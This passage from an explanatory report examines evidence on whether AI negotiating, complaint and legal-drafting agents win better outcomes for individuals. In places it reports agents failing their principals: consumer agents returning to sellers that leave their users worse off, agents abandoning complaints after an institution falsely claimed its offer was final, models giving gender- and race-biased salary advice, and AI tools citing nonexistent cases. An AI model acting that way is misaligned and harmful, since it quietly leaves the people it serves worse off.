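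Two people with the same model can also get different results if one pays for more computing. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) reports that, in a simulated auction market, GPT-5.4 earned $266 when set to do no extra reasoning and $1,936 when set to reason at length. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, which earned $2,570 on a medium setting and $2,976 on a very high one. Extra computing may help most when an agent would otherwise miss something basic. These results suggest diminishing returns, but a free agent with its reasoning turned down to save money could still perform poorly.

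These experiments use different tasks and scoring, so we can't use them to judge whether the gap between the best and worst agents is shrinking. They do show that the gap still existed among models released well after those in Project Deal.

### From colleagues to companies

Zhu and colleagues extend their results to a world in which ordinary consumers run small models on their phones, large merchants run powerful ones in the cloud, and small losses per purchase would add up. This is plausible, but it assumes that firms will have the better agents and that an agent's advantage works the same way when the other side is an institution.

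Firms can afford to develop better agents, including specialised software like the freight programs of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues. They can also train a model on their own negotiations. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports on small models trained by trial and error to sell. One trained version made more profit for the seller without raising the total gain from trade, so the extra profit came out of the buyer's share.

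The cost of running a model grows with every conversation, so a company with millions of customers has a strong reason to use a cheap one. An extra dollar of computing on each of ten million calls would cost it $10 million, while a customer with a $600 dispute could easily justify spending that dollar. So although firms are likely to have better-prepared agents, the customer may have the stronger model on any given call.

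The firm's agent may also have little room to bargain. In Project Deal, each agent could accept any price within its user's limits, but a refund desk may have a fixed policy. The customer's haggling skill then makes little difference, though sending the receipt that the policy requires or asking for a supervisor might help.

Liu's test is closer to this situation. In most of its scenarios, the other side was an institution such as an insurer, a landlord or a hospital's billing office. Sometimes the institution falsely said that its offer was final and that there was nobody else to ask. The language models took the complaint further in only 56 percent of those cases, although they always could. A scripted agent with no language model did so every time. Across the whole test, it got the right outcome without betraying its principal in 92 percent of scenarios, compared with 75 percent for the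 best language model.

The script's designer knew how the test worked, and real institutions are less predictable. The test also used open language models with little or no extra reasoning, so the best commercial agents might do better. Even so, the result suggests that in many disputes with institutions, a cheap agent that reliably follows the right steps could do as well as an expensive one.

However, these experiments, like the tournaments, leave out most of what makes institutions powerful. Project Deal's traders were colleagues with similar stakes who could all walk away, and the sellers' only advantage in the study by Zhu and colleagues was knowing their own costs. Anthropic says it didn't make its market especially competitive, and that agents dealing with corporations might face very different incentives and attempts to manipulate them.

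A person's agent may also keep dealing when the person would be better off walking away. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers knew more than their customers. In some of them, consumer agents kept going back to sellers even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying away. A firm facing agents like that wouldn't need a better negotiator to keep its customers.

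The 2 percent and 12 percent losses therefore can't serve as estimates of what a customer would lose to a company. The real loss could be smaller if the company follows a fixed policy, or larger if the customer has nowhere else to go.

### What a proper test would need

Suppose an internet provider's introductory prices are about to end for several thousand customers. Researchers could randomly offer each customer no agent, a basic agent or a strong one. If the provider cooperated, they could also randomly route the calls to its current staff, a basic agent or a strong agent. Comparing the nine combinations would show whether customers pay more when the firm has a better agent, and whether a basic agent is still better than none.

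The researchers would have to count everyone offered an agent, including people who never used it, as the trials of lawyers did. They should measure what customers gain overall, including time and quality of service as well as price. They should also run the test in areas with and without a rival provider, to separate the effect of the agent's skill from that of the customer's position. The agents should come from several companies, because Liang and Xu's results varied so much between companies.

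Researchers could test whether people notice a poor result by asking them to rate their deal before and after seeing what similar customers paid. They would also need to track prices for a year or more, since the provider might respond by raising its list price or making discounts harder to get.

A test like this would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

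*people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

If monthly bills had a standard deviation of $15 and a study had to detect a $3 difference, it would need 400 people in each group, or 3,600 across all nine. Project Deal needed only 69 people because Anthropic could run the same market four times with the same people and belongings, whereas a real customer can negotiate a given bill only once.

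## Do the same agents serve everyone equally well?

Haiku users in Anthropic's office market lost money by having the weaker model. That would not happen if everyone had the same model. But people would still write different instructions, and the model might still give different users different advice, so a gap between individuals could remain even if the best agent were free.

### One car, hundreds of negotiators

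Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, removed most other reasons for results to differ. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it, and could test both in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise pay a dealer $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants' bonuses depended on how much of the surplus their agents won in the two roles, and a failed negotiation earned nothing.

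Every participant had the same information and the same goal, and every agent ran on the same model. Agents for 299 participants bargained with one another over a car in a round robin. For comparison, another 304 people negotiated over the same car themselves. These counts come from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers.

The results agents got varied slightly more than those of people who haggled for themselves, although a shared model might have been expected to make results more alike. eLLMo reports 16.5 percent higher variance, which means the standard deviation was about 8 percent larger. Around 35 percent of the deals between people split the surplus evenly, at a price of $20,000, but only 14 percent of those between agents did. In an interview with Empiricrafting, Alex Imas explains that people often settle by splitting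 the difference, while agents did so when their instructions told them to.

Because each agent met many others, the economists could see whose agents consistently did well. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes from a talk by Imas, reports that differences between the people who wrote the instructions explained 73 percent of the variation in outcomes. Measured traits such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience explained about 17 percent, and the wording of the instructions explained 63 percent. These figures overlap because a person's traits could affect the result only through what the person wrote.

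One of the traits was gender. When people negotiated for themselves, women did worse than men as sellers. When agents negotiated for them, women's agents did better than men's as sellers. The agents had no information about whom they represented, so something in the instructions must have made the difference. This is a single experiment with one kind of car, so it would be rash to expect the same reversal elsewhere, but it shows that an agent needn't reproduce the disadvantages its user has when negotiating in person.

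### What machine fluency is

The term "machine fluency" comes from Imas and colleagues. In their experiment, poor instructions mostly set limits, while good ones described a strategy. For example, a buyer might write only "don't pay more than $21,000." The agent could follow that instruction and still accept $20,900 in the first round. A more fluent buyer would tell it where to open, how fast to concede, and when a deal is worse than going to the dealer.

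The economists compare a user's instructions to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation. An employer can use pay to encourage an employee to fill the gaps sensibly, but a user can only give instructions, and the model fills the gaps in ways the user may not foresee. Skill at instructing agents also seems to depend on the task, since participants instructed their buying agents better than their selling agents.

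Measured traits account for 17 of the 73 percentage points that individuals explain, which leaves 56. Those 56 points may not all reflect machine fluency. Each participant wrote only one set of instructions per role, so a phrase that happened to work well would look the same as a lasting skill. To tell them apart, researchers would have to bring the same people back to write instructions for a different purchase.

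The economist Andrey Fradkin, one of the interviewers and a co-author of *The Coasean Singularity*, doubts that the effect will last. He expects personal assistants to hand negotiations to a specialist bargaining agent, which would depend much less on how the user phrased the request. Imas agrees that designers could avoid the problem this way, and says the paper shows that it can occur but doesn't predict that it will. Such an agent would help the least fluent users most.

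### Patience is free to set

Liang and Xu set their agents' patience in the instructions using a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after each extra round of talks. A deal worth $100 in the first round is worth $81 in the third with a factor of 0.9, but only $16 with a factor of 0.4.

Buyers got an average of 70.9 percent of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 percent when the factors were swapped. Bargaining theory predicts a much bigger swing, from about 91 percent to 13 percent, so the models responded to patience in the right direction but too weakly.

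In Liang and Xu's analysis, patience explained roughly 14 percent of the total variation in buyers' shares. It was the strongest influence they tested, and they attribute 90 percent of the *explained* variation to it. But everything they varied in that analysis, including the models' capability, explained only about 15 percent of the total. Most of the variation had other causes, such as differences between companies' models.

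Liang and Xu distinguish the principal's economic patience, which depends on how much delay harms them, from the strategic patience in the agent's instructions, which the principal can choose freely. A round between two agents takes seconds, so someone who needs a flat by Friday can still have an agent haggle for ten rounds on Tuesday. That could help people who usually give in early because they are anxious or tired, but not someone whose insurer takes three weeks to answer each message.

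The best setting also varied with the role and the model, so "always be patient" isn't a safe rule for every user.

### Why asking for toughness did so little

In Project Deal, by contrast, asking for a tough agent made no clear difference. The results are compatible because toughness and patience are different instructions. A request to be tough may change an agent's tone without changing which offers it accepts. A discount factor, which sets how patient an agent is, changes how much a deal in a later round is worth to it. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where both agents knew the discount factors, it also changed what the other agent expected.

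The studies also collected instructions differently. Anthropic drew its agents' instructions from interviews, while Imas and colleagues used what participants wrote themselves. An interview can draw out a price limit or preference that a less fluent user wouldn't have thought to mention, and it puts everyone's answers into a similar form. That may partly explain why instructions mattered so little in Project Deal. No experiment has yet compared the two methods with the same people, but providers could add an interview at little cost.

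The studies also differ on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while in Project Deal the model mattered more than the instructions. How much variation a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it. A few words about manner in a short interview allow less variation than a whole strategy, and two similar models allow less than Opus and Haiku. So we can't use these percentages to rank instructions and models in general.

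### People prefer advice to delegation

A good agent is of little use to someone who keeps overruling it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person privately knew what each colour was worth to them. They played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Gemini model. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could edit. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the help on any turn.

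When participants were asked which AI they would want in another game, 44 percent chose the advisor, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's earnings. Groups without AI achieved 53.7 percent of the greatest possible surplus, and access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points. Access to the advisor added 0.6 points and access to the coach added 2.6, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

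The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, so people weren't randomly assigned to have AI or not.

The gain per person was smaller, at 2.8 points. About 65 percent of players used the delegate for at least one proposal, and dividing 2.8 by that share, the same method as in the trials of lawyers, gives 4.3 points. But the method assumes that only a player's own use of the agent matters, and here players could also gain from the better offers that other people's delegates made. People who never used the delegate to propose a trade earned slightly more in those games than people who did, perhaps because they received better offers or because good bargainers saw no need for help. The difference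 from the groups without AI could also be chance.

How players used the AI's advice is clearer. They changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 percent of players revised an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first decision 96 percent of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Time pressure may explain some of this, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about ten of them to answer.

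Using an agent well involves knowing what to tell it and when not to use it. People who trusted AI more before the game used it more. Players who found the game mentally demanding tended to earn less and were more likely to want AI, which suggests that delegation could help weaker bargainers catch up. But the people who wanted no AI had the least confidence in their own play, so some who might benefit will turn it down.

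Overruling an agent can be the right choice. The game gave every chip an exact value, so the delegate had complete information about its user's preferences. But in Anthropic's book-trading market, agents often wrongly predicted which book their user would prefer, so a user who overruled one might well have been right. A sensible arrangement would let the agent negotiate the price and leave decisions that depend on taste or circumstances to the user.

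### When the agent knows who is asking

Even two equally fluent users may get different advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked language models to advise job candidates who were identical except for gender. In the first study, which used 6,000 queries, candidates stated their gender, and the recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men. In the second, the researchers sent 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

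Differences like these can add up over a career. If a $1,594 gap in the recommendation carried over to starting pay, and both candidates then got raises of 3 percent a year, the woman would earn about $18,300 less over ten years. But the study measured only the models' advice, and nobody in it negotiated. A user might ignore the recommended figure, or an employer might refuse it.

When recommending what to ask for, the models also ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. The prompts contained nothing about children or the candidate's preferences. The rankings closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner.

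A woman who wants remote work might be pleased with this advice, but a woman who would rather have stock options gets it too. It looks like ordinary personalized advice, and she can't see the list that a man with the same CV would get. An agent negotiating for her could act on these priorities without showing them to her.

Women's agents did better as sellers in the used-car experiment, which seems to conflict with this finding. But those agents had a clear goal and no information about their user's gender, while the career advisers were given the gender and had to infer the goal. Users can reduce this guesswork by stating a target and ranking the terms before asking for advice. Providers could also have their agents ask for the target and priorities instead of inferring them from a name.

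Born and colleagues used only names that Americans associate with white people, and they didn't vary income. An earlier audit, *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024), varied race in several situations, including haggling over a purchase. Models gave less favourable advice for names associated with Black people and women, and the worst advice for names associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the question, such as an estimate of the item's value, largely removed the differences. Newer models may behave differently, but a shopping agent can easily apply this remedy by looking up the price before it gives advice.

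### What happened when car buyers went online

An older technology, the internet referral service, did narrow a gap of this kind. In *Consumer Information and Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2003) compared the new-car prices paid by people who used one such service, Autobytel, and people who didn't. Among those who didn't, Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2 percent more than others, or $500 on a $25,000 car. Differences in income, education and search costs explained around 65 percent of that premium. Among Autobytel users, minority buyers paid nearly the same as white buyers, whatever their income or education.

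The service passed a buyer's request for a particular car to a dealer, who then contacted the buyer with a price. The dealer had less chance to judge from a buyer's appearance or manner how much they would pay. The buyer could look up prices online and didn't have to haggle well in a showroom. The dealer also had a reason to treat the service's customers decently, because the service could send future customers elsewhere, and this gave one-shot buyers some of the bargaining power of a repeat player.

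People who chose to use Autobytel may have been better informed or more eager for a bargain than those who didn't. The economists tried to account for this, but they couldn't assign buyers to the service at random. The result is still encouraging, because the people at the greatest disadvantage in a showroom gained the most.

AI agents can reproduce much of this. CarEdge, a car-buying company, sells an AI negotiator that contacts dealers under an alias, so dealers never get the buyer's real phone number or email address, according to Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). An agent can also collect competing quotes, which do more than an alias to lower a dealer's price.

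But an Autobytel request left little room for machine fluency, because buyers just chose a car and filled in a form. A confident negotiator's form looked much like anyone else's. An AI agent that takes open-ended instructions brings back some of the differences the form removed. It may also know its user's name, history and income even when the dealer doesn't, so hiding those details from the dealer won't prevent the kind of bias Born and colleagues found. For a standard purchase, an agent that asks every user the same few questions may be fairer than one that adapts to each user's personality.

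Concealing a person behind an agent may also put that person at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less than players presented as human in mixed groups, even when the AI players were described as delegates for humans. The other players could leave them out by making a deal among themselves. A dealer with one customer can't do that, so the penalty may be smaller in an ordinary sale. If it does carry over, a buyer who usually faces discrimination could still get a better deal by using an agent, while a buyer who is usually treated well might do better in person.

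### Who uses the better agent

A tool can remove the gap among its users but leave most of the overall gap in place. Minority buyers gained the most from Autobytel but were less likely to be online. Suppose a group pays a 2 percent premium, and a service eliminates it for the 30 percent who use it. The group's average premium falls only to 1.4 percent. If the people who already got the best prices sign up first, the gap between groups may not shrink at all.

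Autobytel charged dealers, so it was free to buyers. Many newer services charge users or reserve some features for those who pay, as Meta does with Muse's phone calls. CarEdge's chief executive told Fortune that its negotiator had helped more than 2,000 paying customers in roughly two months after its July 2025 launch. That count doesn't show whether dealers would otherwise have overcharged those customers, and there is little public data on the incomes of people who pay for better agents.

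Who would benefit from a better agent depends partly on its price. Suppose it costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and gets prices 2 percent lower than the free one. That is about the advantage a strong buyer's agent had over the weakest in the shopping simulation by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. A user would have to negotiate over at least $12,000 of purchases a year to recover the subscription fee. A household with $30,000 of such purchases would save $600 and come out $360 ahead. A household with $3,000 would save only $60 and lose $180 after the fee, so it would do better to keep the free agent and pay the higher prices.

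A fee for each case would suit the smaller household better, because the household would pay for the strong agent only when buying a car or disputing a large bill. Someone with no savings may still struggle if the fee is due before the agent has won anything.

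## What have AI legal and consumer tools won for individuals so far?

People were using software to contest parking tickets long before AI agents could phone a company, and many now use AI to draft lawsuits, complaints and appeals. The evidence on what they gained varies widely in quality. Some of it consists of anecdotes from individual users, and some of companies' claims about their own products. Observational studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, while randomised trials, such as the trials of lawyers, assign people to groups at random.

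Most of the studies cover chatbots that draft a document for someone to send. Agents that also send the document and follow up for a reply have been on the mass market for only a few months.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay became known for helping drivers contest parking tickets. In 2016 its founder, Joshua Browder, told the Guardian that it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets in London and New York, or 64 percent. This figure comes from the company and has no comparison group. Some of those drivers would have won by writing their own letters, and drivers who appeal probably have better grounds than drivers who pay. The tool could still have saved people a lot of money by persuading them to appeal when they would otherwise have paid, even if its letters were no better than theirs.

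DoNotPay later promised much more, advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), the company never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also objected to a claim that DoNotPay could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

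The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had no evidence for a claim about legal work in general, so the case provides little evidence about how well the tool handles parking tickets. A tool can be good at filling in one kind of appeal without being comparable to a lawyer.

### AI for legal aid staff

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), Chien and Kim gave 91 people who already help clients one or two months of access to paid AI tools, and 90 percent of the participants reported being more productive. A randomly chosen subset also got extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Everyone had the AI, so the randomized comparison tested only the extra support.

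Participants reported the productivity figure themselves, and it doesn't measure whether clients won more often or whether the offices served more of them. Chien and Kim write that low-income Americans lack adequate help with 90 percent of their civil legal problems. If lawyers adequately handle the other 10 percent, doubling what each lawyer gets done would still leave 80 percent without enough help. Chien and Kim think tools designed under the direction of legal aid lawyers could reach far more people than tools lawyers use themselves.

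### Suing without a lawyer

The largest body of data comes from American federal courts. For nearly two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11 percent of civil cases there, not counting prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new filers would otherwise have stayed out of court.

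Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 39,167 cases in 2025, about twice the earlier average, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. That matters for debt courts, where the people who lose by default are defendants. Most debt suits are in state courts, so the federal figures can't show whether AI is getting more debtors to respond, but they contain no sign that it is.

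The new plaintiffs did not do clearly better or worse than earlier ones. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days of filing:

| How the case ended | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Dismissal by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Loss | 19% | 13% |
| Win | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a rise in settlements and a fall in losses as possible signs that people are doing better. But a rise in dismissals offsets half of the fall in losses, and a dismissed plaintiff usually gets nothing either. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79 to 76 percent.

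Even if the odds of success don't change, more people can get settlements when more people file. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Filing a federal case costs $405 unless the court waives the fee. Whether plaintiffs as a group gained depends on how much the settlements were worth, which these figures don't include.

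It is also hard to say how much of the growth AI caused. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone got access to chatbots at once, which left no comparison group. Georgetown Law's response points to rising household debt, since people who fall behind on their bills can't afford lawyers. It also points to federal agencies cutting back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to bring their own cases. Hardship may well have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of self-represented defendants fell.

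People are certainly using AI to draft court filings, though nobody knows exactly how many filings involve it. Shah and Levy ran a detection program on 1,600 federal complaints from people with and without lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The results of such programs can depend heavily on their settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes one that flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own estimate using filings that cited made-up cases, since those filings almost certainly came from AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports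 that the estimate also covers San Francisco and excludes debt collection cases.

### Do AI-drafted lawsuits do better?

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other federal statutes. The study flagged complaints that combined unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of chatbots. The main comparison leaves out complaints on standard court forms, where AI drafting is harder to spot.

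The AI-flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. Outright wins were too rare to compare, at about 3 of 47 judgments in AI-flagged cases and 28 of 333 in the others.

This doesn't show that using AI made anyone's case worse. First-time filers, who may bring weaker claims, accounted for 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints and 70 percent of the others. The comparison group also probably includes people who had a chatbot check a draft and then rewrote it, so the study mostly compares heavy, visible use of AI with everything else.

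Timing may also explain part of the gap. AI drafting became more common each year, so the AI-flagged cases are newer on average. Recent cases that have already ended are likely to be ones a judge dismissed quickly, while stronger cases from the same months are still going. Cohen-Sasson warns that the results cover only cases that have ended and that many recent ones are still pending.

More poor people sued without a lawyer after ChatGPT's release, but the number of better-off people doing so grew faster. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Combined with the study's average filing counts, this implies that filings with a waiver grew by about 31 percent and filings without one by about 72 percent. If AI is behind the increase, it may be giving individuals in general more access to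 the courts while widening the gap between richer and poorer people.

### Invented citations

AI tools sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide list of cases in which courts have penalised people over AI errors. The list had passed 1,200 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them American, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). It includes both lawyers and people representing themselves, and a federal court ordered one lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700.

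The list can't be used to estimate how often AI-drafted filings contain invented cases, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and acted on, and nobody has a reliable count of all the filings that used AI. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, relays lawyers' accounts of fabricated citations and long-rejected arguments in suits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments. These are anecdotes, but the rejected arguments may be harder to fix than the fabricated citations. A provider can have software look up every citation before the user files, but that check won't catch a real case that doesn't support the user's argument.

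### Complaints about banks and lenders

The best evidence that AI has won something for individuals comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency. A customer describes a problem with a bank, lender or credit bureau, and the company has to respond. It may offer money or another remedy, such as changed loan terms, or it may only explain why it is offering nothing.

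*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined more than 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to March 2024. The share that a detection program judged almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent by March 2024. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies offered some kind of relief for 49.3 percent of those that looked AI-written and 39.9 percent of those that looked human-written.

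That 9.4-point gap could come from differences in who chose to use AI. Those people may have been more persistent or better informed, or had stronger claims. To account for this, Shin and colleagues looked for something that affects whether people use AI but not whether they deserve relief. They used two features of a person's zip code, measured before ChatGPT existed: the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. People used AI more in areas where either share was higher.

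In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in relief rates between areas by the difference in AI use, like the calculation for tenants who were offered lawyers. The researchers' model is more elaborate and gives an estimated effect of 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. On that estimate, about 7 in every 100 people who used AI got relief they would otherwise have missed.

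The study also suggests that the people who used AI had worse prospects to begin with. This is easiest to see in the odds of relief, meaning the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it:

- Before any adjustment, the odds were about 46 percent higher for AI-written complaints.
- Among complaints about similar issues filed at similar times, they were about 22 percent higher, so part of the raw gap came from what people were complaining about.
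- In the model that used the zip codes, they were about 40 percent higher.

The last adjustment raised the estimate, but it should have lowered it if AI users had been unusually capable complainers. This implies that a simple comparison of similar complaints understates what AI did for them, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the last model also accounted for more local characteristics. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI can act as an equaliser.

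This finding depends on the zip code features affecting relief only through AI use. The researchers found no statistically significant link between those features and relief before ChatGPT, which supports that assumption. They also adjusted for income, education and the content of each complaint. But something else could have changed in the same areas after 2022. For instance, a credit-repair company might have started filing complaints for customers there. In an earlier version of the study, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) acknowledged that the method can't capture every hidden difference between people who use AI and people who don't.

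The study therefore included three randomised experiments, in which a total of 1,010 participants played employees handling complaints. Some complaints were clearer, more coherent and more professional than others, as they would be after AI editing, but the facts were the same. Participants were more likely to offer relief when the writing was better. This is good evidence that presentation matters, but the participants weren't spending a bank's money, and the experiments didn't give AI to a random selection of people with real complaints.

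It is less clear whether the advantage will last. Everyone can benefit if better writing helps a company see that a customer is right. But if employees simply favour the most professional letters, AI users gain partly at the expense of people who write their own, and the advantage shrinks as more people use AI. The data end when fewer than one complaint in ten was AI-written, which is too early to tell these possibilities apart.

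Evidence on who uses AI for complaints is moderately encouraging. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) reports slightly higher use in areas where people have less education, but lower use in rural areas than in cities. Because these figures are for areas, the people using AI in a less educated area may still be its more educated residents.

### Insurance appeals

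Health insurance looks like an unusually good opportunity for AI, because appeals often succeed and many people never make one. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of how often insurers refused advance approval for treatment in 2025. Patients who appealed to five large insurers won about half the time, and in some plans nine times in ten. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance. About a fifth said they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year, and only about half of those had appealed.

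With these figures, we can compare two ways in which AI might help. Suppose insurers turn down 100 patients, 50 appeal, and 25 of those win. If AI improves the appeals that people already make, so that 60 percent succeed instead of 50, another 5 patients win. If AI instead gets the other 50 to appeal, it does as much good even if only one in ten of them wins, and at a success rate of 35 percent it adds 17 or 18 winners. People who don't appeal may have weaker cases, but those cases would have to be very much weaker for better letters to matter more than getting people to send one. (The survey and the Bloomberg analysis cover different kinds of insurance, so this is only a rough guide.)

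A tool's success rate means little by itself, because a company whose customers win half their appeals may have added nothing to their chances. Unell gives success rates from about 35 percent in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act to more than 80 percent in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older Americans. A tool that won 70 percent of its appeals would be doing very well if its users had Affordable Care Act plans, but badly if they had Medicare Advantage. To show how much its tool helps, a company would have to compare its users with similar patients in the same plans, and report how many of its users would not otherwise have appealed.

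*How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) recommends that patients use AI to fight insurers that use it themselves. There is good reason to expect this to help. In Unell's example, an insurer insists on an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned a similar refusal, an AI tool can find the decision and reuse its wording, much as a repeat player would reuse an argument that worked. But even with a good letter, patients still have unpaid bills while they wait for an answer, and some in the survey said that their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the debt to a collection agency during that time.

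### Bills and refunds

The evidence is weakest for the newest products. In one anecdote reported by NPR, Bob Lindsey, a retired technology enthusiast in Houston, gave Meta's Muse access to his email. Muse found that a shop was advertising shirts for less than he had recently paid. Lindsey asked customer service to refund the difference, but they refused. Muse then suggested how to ask for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He told NPR that he would never have thought of asking.

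Lindsey also had Muse call companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which together save him about $500 a year. That total doesn't show how much came from bargaining. Cancelling an unwanted subscription saves money, but it takes no bargaining skill, and the customer gives up the service.

xAI's Grok Bot phones businesses for paying subscribers, waits on hold and negotiates bills, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Users are legally responsible for the calls, and long calls, including time on hold, use up their weekly allowance. OpenAI's account of a dot that looks for a better internet deal is an example of the product's intended use, not a measured result.

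We would need the average saving across all users, including those who saved nothing, but NPR's report doesn't give it. Lindsey's $500 can't stand in for that average. If one user in a hundred saved $500 a year and the rest saved nothing, the average would be $5. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, suggests that bill-negotiating agents could cost companies billions, because insurers and telephone companies have profited from customers who never complain. For Muse's first ten million users to cost companies even $1 billion a year, they would have to save an average of $100 each. That is possible, since a single forgotten subscription can cost that much, but Lindsey's saving isn't evidence that the average user saves $100.

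### Where gains should be largest

AI probably helps most when the rules already favor people who would otherwise have done nothing. For example, a patient who would never have appealed a mistaken refusal of treatment can get that treatment with one letter. AI probably helps least when the institution has discretion or the facts are disputed, because a better letter can't force the institution to agree and can't supply missing proof.

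| Area | What people did before | What the decision depends on | Result | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking tickets | Some paid without appealing | Mostly fixed rules | 64% overturned, with no comparison | Company claim |
| Federal lawsuits | Many probably didn't sue | Often contested facts | More settlements, but similar odds | Observational |
| Financial complaints | Complained without AI | The company's own judgement | About 7 points more likely to get relief | Observational, plus experiments on presentation |
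| Insurance appeals | About half didn't appeal | Plan rules and medical judgement | Appeals often succeed; AI's effect unknown | No comparison of AI users with others |
| Refunds and bills | One user hadn't thought of asking | The company's own judgement | $54.11, and about $500 a year | Anecdote |

The federal lawsuits fit the prediction fairly well. People who probably stayed out of court in the past are now suing, and some get settlements, but AI hasn't visibly improved anyone's chances when the facts are in dispute. Insurance appeals fit it too, although so far the gains there are only potential.

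The financial complaints don't fit as neatly. These people were already complaining, the companies had plenty of freedom to refuse, and AI still seems to have helped. In Lindsey's case, the shop's policy was against him. Employees with the freedom to refuse can also make exceptions, and may do so if the customer asks well and the cost is small. Contested facts may therefore limit what AI can win more than an institution's discretion does, at least when little money is at stake. But this is only a guess, because the disputes in the table differ greatly, as does the quality of the evidence.

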